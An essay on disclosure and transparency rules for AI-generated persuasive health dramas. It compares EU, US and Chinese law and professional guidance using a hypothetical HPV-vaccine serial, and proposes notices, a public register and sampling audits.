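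To tell good judgement from indiscriminate distrust, researchers would have to test both messages that deserve belief and messages that don't. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) took this approach to a different question in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asking 320 people to use an AI's prediction to help them predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course. Adding a written explanation made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their decisions became no more accurate. If the researchers had measured only how much people trusted the AI, the explanations would have looked like an improvement.

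The same design would work for Amina's story. Some viewers would see the accurate version and others the exaggerated one, and half of each group would first learn the ministry's aim. If disclosure made viewers doubt the exaggeration but not the accurate portrayal of the nurse, it would be helping them judge. An equal drop in belief in both would mean it was only making them suspicious. Marusich and colleagues cite one encouraging result, in which a permanent disclaimer helped people rely more appropriately on an AI's answers, but the questions were logic problems from a law school admission test.

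If the message is true, indiscriminate distrust would do harm, because some mothers would turn down a vaccine they would have wanted for their daughters. The ministry could still respond honestly by telling viewers where to check the fictional nurse's claims and offering them a conversation with a real nurse afterwards.

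## Disclosure rules and what they leave hidden

The ministry behind Amina's story could choose to disclose everything about it, but many sponsors will disclose only what the law requires. Suppose the ministry is in an EU country and pays a studio to make the serial. AI writes the scripts and generates realistic faces and voices. A platform uses each viewer's age, district and search history to pick a version, and after the last episode a chatbot answers questions about the HPV vaccine. A mother who watches might want to know who paid for the serial, what they want her to do, whether the women on screen exist, and why she got this version.

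### The EU's rules on AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is almost entirely about disclosing the use of AI. It puts duties on providers, who supply an AI system or run one under their own name, and on deployers, who use one professionally.

The disclosure rules are simplest for the chatbot. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The ministry is the provider if it has the chatbot built and runs it under its own name. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go further, though they do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, a chatbot that gives health advice will probably have to remind people during the conversation that it is an AI. They also say that an AI agent,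 meaning a system that carries out tasks for someone, must reveal whom it is acting for, which Article 50 itself does not require. An agent that wrote to parents on the ministry's behalf would therefore have to name the ministry.

Companies whose software generates video, sound, pictures or text must also mark the output so that other software can recognise it as artificial. Viewers can't see this mark. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed this duty until 2 December, but only for systems on the market before August. That delay is over, so all of Article 50 now applies. However, nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August.

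If the platform used a phone's camera to read viewers' moods and choose the next scene, it would have to tell them it was reading their moods. The notice would not need to explain why, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Article 50 does not require the platform to tell a woman that it uses her search history to guess what frightens her, because this involves no camera footage or other biometric data.

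Deployers must disclose deepfakes. The European Commission's guidelines count a fake of anyone who could plausibly exist, whereas most people use the word only for a fake of a real person. The guidelines give fully AI-generated actors as an example of what is likely to mislead, so Amina would probably count, although she resembles nobody in particular. An advertisement in which mice argue about cheese would not count, according to the guidelines, so a ministry could leave out the visible label if it told the story of Amina's family with mice instead of people.

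The law is more lenient with evidently fictional works, requiring only that deepfakes be disclosed in a way that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment. But when a deepfake is both creative and informative, the Commission says the informative side prevails and the normal label applies. Amina's story would therefore seem to need the normal label, because the nurse explains the vaccine. Oddly, this means an openly educational serial needs the more prominent AI label, while one that passes for an ordinary family drama has a better claim to the discreet one. An inspector could reject that claim, but would first have to recognize that the drama was meant to inform viewers.

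The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can sign voluntarily, describes the normal label as the letters "AI" in capitals, large enough to notice without effort. A video should show the label at the start, again after any advertising break and, where possible, at regular intervals. The Commission offers a free icon for this. According to the code, the label is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content".

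Published text has a separate rule. If AI writes an article about HPV for the ministry's website, the ministry must label it, because public health is a matter of public interest. The ministry can omit the label if someone with relevant knowledge checks the facts, not just the spelling, and a named person or body takes editorial responsibility. This exemption is sensible, since a doctor's review helps readers more than a label would. But because the rule only covers published text, viewers would probably see no AI label if human actors performed an AI-written script.

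The duty to label Amina may fall on the studio rather than the ministry. In the Commission's view, a company that orders an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer, and the same reasoning would apply to the ministry. Platforms and broadcasters that only show the serial are not deployers either. A studio that fails to label can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small studio, the limit is the lower of the two.

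A studio could therefore comply with Article 50 by telling the mother only that AI had made the faces. In the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing only that AI was involved made no difference to a chatbot's influence, while revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved that influence.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the same law bans some manipulative uses of AI outright. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, the ban applies only if several conditions are all met. Someone must supply or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must be meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", as INNOQ's *Article 5* page puts it. They must also lead people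 to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

Because the ban requires harm, it does not cover most well-meant manipulation. In the version where the nurse says that most unvaccinated girls will get cervical cancer, the technique is deceptive, impairs the mother's judgement, and may well change her decision, but her daughter then gets a vaccine that protects her. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an official explanation of the ban, describes significant harm as sufficiently important damage to physical or psychological health or to finances. A story might cause such harm if it left viewers with a lasting terror of cancer or persuaded them to refuse treatment they needed. An ordinary exaggeration in favour of a good vaccine almost certainly would not.

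A neighbouring clause bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. The list does not include grief, and the version that uses a woman's memory of losing her mother would probably be legal under both clauses, even though it is the most troubling of the five on several philosophical accounts.

The word "subliminal" may also cause confusion, because Doré and colleagues used it for the way an absorbing story lowers resistance, while the recital's example is sounds and images that people cannot perceive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that a technique can count even when people know about it, if they can't resist it. Soap opera viewers see and hear everything in the show, and many of them resist its message.

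The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* permit research on how people respond to deceptive AI, but the exemption for work on a system before its release does not cover testing it in real-world conditions. A ministry that showed ordinary viewers a hundred versions to pick one for broadcast would find it hard to defend this as pure science.

### Rules about money and politics

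Older laws on advertising and broadcasting come closer to requiring disclosure of who paid. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising is a better model for persuasive AI than Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The regulation requires a political advertisement to be recognisable as one and to name its sponsor. A sponsor that uses personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria and logic of the targeting.

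Amina's story would normally fall outside this regulation. The regulation covers messages for politicians and parties and messages designed to influence a vote or a law, and it exempts ordinary official information. But if parliament were debating whether to make the vaccine compulsory, and the ministry designed the serial to win support for the bill, the regulation would apply and viewers would have a right to know which bill the drama concerned.

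The EU's Digital Services Act matters more in everyday cases. If the ministry pays a platform to promote an episode, the episode counts as an advertisement even though nobody is selling anything. The platform must tell viewers that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid, and the main criteria for showing it to them. A mother who sees the promoted episode gets this information, but her sister may get none of it if a friend sends her the same clip. The platform must tell the mother why she saw the episode, but not that AI rewrote the plot for people like her.

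American law makes a similar distinction. A broadcaster that receives money or anything else of value for airing a programme must announce who provided it. Most first broadcasts of the White House drug office's dramas needed no announcement because the office had not firmly promised to pay. The Federal Communications Commission's rules go further for programmes on controversial public issues. A station given such a programme free, as an inducement to broadcast it, must say so at the beginning and the end. Cheap AI production could make this rule more important, since an agency that can offer stations a finished serial for nothing has less need to buy airtime. But the rule applies to broadcasters, and much of the audience for short dramas watches on phones.

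The federal ban on covert propaganda has no such limit. Since 1951, Congress's spending laws have barred agencies from using their money for unauthorised publicity or propaganda. Government auditors read this as forbidding agencies to hide that they produced the material. In 2015 they found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the ban by getting supporters to post an identical message about clean water from their own social media accounts. The supporters knew the agency had written the message, but the people who read their posts did not. By the same reasoning, a federal health agency that made Amina's story would have to name itself wherever the serial appeared.

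The ban has gaps too. It does not cover state governments, charities or companies spending their own money. The Justice Department argued in 2005 that the ban does not apply to purely factual material, and an agency could try that argument for a drama in which every medical claim is true. An agency that is named still doesn't have to state its aim.

### China's labels

China requires a visible label on AI-made content and has added rules for micro-dramas. Xinhua reports that a policy document on the industry and a unified label took effect on 1 September 2026. In *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (Cui, 2026), the broadcasting official Wang Xiaoliang said that AI dramas must be labelled as AI-made, and that platforms must check that producers have permission to use a person's face or voice.

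The authorities removed 68,000 micro-dramas in the first part of 2026 and told platforms to act against more than 1,200 accounts. More than 90 per cent of the content they targeted was AI-made, as were more than 90 per cent of new titles. These figures therefore do not show that AI dramas break the rules more often than others.

If a provincial health commission in China paid for Amina's story, viewers should learn that AI had made it, but none of the duties Wang described would require anyone to disclose who had paid or why. Jiang reported that the regulator also wants platforms to have people review everything before release, which could catch the nurse's false statistic. This review is much less useful when the government is the sponsor, because a platform's reviewer can't easily reject the government's own message.

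### Professional guidance

Professional codes can require more than the law does, but those for health communicators have so far focused on accuracy and AI. *AI helpful, but must be used cautiously* (McGill, 2025) describes American guidelines from the National Public Health Information Coalition and Discourse Labs. Their five principles are to protect the public, build credibility through accuracy, keep human judgement central, advance the health of all communities, and improve the work responsibly. The guidelines include a model policy, sample notices about AI-generated content, and a checklist that asks staff to confirm that citations are real, which would help with Amina's nurse. None of the five principles mentions persuasion or sponsorship.

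Hu and Jiang, two kidney doctors in Qingdao, make a more detailed proposal in *Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health*. Every realistic AI video for patients would carry a clear label, a statement that no real clinician is speaking, and an easy way to opt out. A hospital committee would rate the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains after safeguards, and give the video up to two points for each of four principles: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. Based on the two ratings, the committee would encourage the video, permit it under supervision, send it back for redesign or prohibit it.

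Under this approach, producers log every change, and certain changes or complaints trigger a new review. Both features would suit a drama with a hundred versions. Hu and Jiang also want hospitals to measure whether patients understood the video and whether some groups understood it less well than others.

However, the scoring has a flaw when applied to persuasive stories. A serial that secretly exploited a woman's bereavement could score zero for autonomy and still get six points out of eight, which is in the middle band, if the committee judged it beneficial, harmless and fair. A ministry that adopted the scheme should reject any story that scores zero for autonomy.

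The table compares what each regime would require for Amina's story.

| Regime | Sponsor | Aim | AI origin | Tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No, except for AI agents | No | Yes, for the chatbot and realistic characters | No, unless the system reads faces or other biometric data |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No (bans some techniques but requires no notice) | No | No | No |
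| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, if the ministry pays a platform to promote it | Only that it is an advertisement | No general duty | Main criteria for showing the advertisement |
| EU political advertising regulation | Yes, if the serial promotes a bill | That it is political, and which bill | No | Yes, if the ministry targets people with personal data |
| US broadcast sponsorship rules | Yes, if the station gets payment, or a free programme on a controversial issue | No | No | No |
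| US ban on covert propaganda | Yes, for federal agencies | No | No | No |
| China's AI and micro-drama rules | No announced duty | No announced duty | Yes | No announced duty |
| US guidelines for health communicators | Not among the principles | Not among the principles | Sample notices | Not among the principles |
| Hu and Jiang's proposal | Not in the minimum notice | Not in the minimum notice | Yes, and that no real clinician is speaking | Not in the minimum notice |

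The column for the aim has the fewest entries, although the mother would most need to know the aim to judge the serial. Lawmakers have mostly worried that people will mistake fakes for reality or not know who paid for an advertisement. Viewers can know that Amina's story isn't real and who paid for it, and still take it for entertainment rather than a campaign.

### Before the story, after it, or on file

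A notice before the story is the only kind that lets viewers decide whether to watch. It is also the most likely to weaken the story's effect, since an explicit warning in the hearing protection experiment made people less absorbed in the story. Many people will miss the notice because they join halfway through or see only a clip. The EU's code addresses this problem for AI labels by building the label into the picture and repeating it after breaks. A sponsor's name could be shown the same way.

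Disclosure in the closing credits doesn't interrupt the story, but on a phone the next episode may start before viewers have read them. An epilogue is better because it is part of the programme. It can also include details that few viewers want to read before a drama, such as a vaccine's side effects and where to get independent advice. But a viewer who learns of a ministry's role only at the end has already watched an hour of its message. Most sponsors should therefore give a short notice before the programme and the details afterwards.

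Neither notice helps a doctor who wants to check what other people saw, but a public register would. For each campaign, it could include the sponsor, the budget, the aim, the evidence for the medical claims, every version, and the rules for deciding who gets which version. Sabido's values grid would be a good first page for each entry. The register has a precedent in the EU, which already requires the largest platforms to keep an archive of advertisements.

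Hardly any viewers would look at the register, but it only takes one doctor or journalist to spot the nurse's false statistic. Software could highlight the lines that differ between versions, so they wouldn't have to read a hundred nearly identical scripts. The rules for tailoring are harder to publish if a model learned them from data and nobody wrote them down. The sponsor could instead publish what information the model uses and which groups received which versions, without exposing any individual.

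A register's reliability depends on what the sponsor enters in it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make the same point about statements of purpose and conclude that these statements should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could draw a random sample from the platform's records of what people saw and compare it with the register.

The work an audit takes depends on how common misleading versions are. Suppose 5 of the 100 versions of a three-minute episode are misleading. An auditor who watches 20 at random has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. To reach 95 per cent she has to watch 45, which takes over two hours, so it is reasonable to watch all 100 in five hours instead. Sampling is much more useful for very large campaigns. If 5 per cent of 10,000 versions are misleading, she can reach 95 per cent by watching 59 at random, which takes about three hours. If only 1 per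 cent are misleading, she needs 299 versions and about 15 hours. Audits are therefore feasible even for heavily tailored campaigns, but they will miss rare versions, including one written for a few frightened people.

### A notice for Amina's story

Before the first episode, the ministry could show and read out this notice:

> The Ministry of Health paid for this drama to encourage parents to have their daughters vaccinated against HPV. AI created the people you will see, and none of them is real. We chose this version based on your age and district. The other versions, and the evidence for what the nurse tells Amina, are on the ministry's website.

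The full notice takes about 23 seconds to read aloud, an eighth of a three-minute episode, which is too long to repeat in every episode. Later episodes could open with "A Ministry of Health drama in favour of HPV vaccination, made with AI". This shorter notice puts the sponsor and the aim first because viewers are least likely to guess them. It doesn't say that AI drafted the script, but that detail matters less once a doctor has checked the script, and it can go in the register.

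The notice also doesn't disclose that the ministry in this example was using viewers' search histories. An honest disclosure might read, "We chose this version because your searches suggest that you lost your mother as a child." No ministry would want to broadcast that, so this kind of tailoring fails the publicity test.

### Artistic freedom, label fatigue and cost

The duty to disclose should depend on how a story was commissioned. If a sponsor pays for a story in order to change what people do, or has the right to approve the script for that purpose, the audience should know. Writers may object that a notice makes a drama feel like a public information leaflet before it starts, and that no one makes novelists declare their opinions. They are right that a duty to label any story with a message would be absurd and oppressive. Under the narrower rule, a playwright who happens to believe in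 vaccines would not have to give notice, and neither would a comedy writer who took a free suggestion about designated drivers, though the public health school that made the suggestion could list it in the register. A ministry has a much weaker claim to artistic freedom than a playwright does, and if its writers want to make an ambiguous film about vaccination, it can fund them without approving the script.

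Disclosure rules are harder to apply to a charity whose government dislikes it. In some countries, officials already force organisations with foreign funding to label themselves in ways meant to discredit them, and naming the funder of a drama about domestic violence or gay teenagers could endanger its makers. In such cases, an independent body could keep the funder's name confidential, while the notice still stated the drama's aim.

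Label fatigue is also a problem. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people see so many notices that they stop noticing them. AI labels are especially prone to this. When most new dramas are AI-made, as in China, viewers would guess this without a label. Dramas that a ministry or company has commissioned to change behaviour are presumably much rarer, so a notice about sponsor and aim would stand out more. It would continue to stand out only if regulators did not extend it to every story with a loosely prosocial theme.

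The notice costs a small charity almost nothing, and the EU's icon is free. A charity with three versions could upload the scripts to a register in an afternoon. But an audit would take a few days of a specialist's time, which could cost more than an episode made at A Yan's prices. Regulators could reserve audits for campaigns that reach large audiences or tailor stories with personal data, and require only a notice and a register entry from the rest. The EU's code already scales its internal checks to an organisation's size, but audience size would be a better measure for AI drama. Any staff-based rule would class the three people who made *The Inverse Zone* as a tiny organisation, despite their huge audience.
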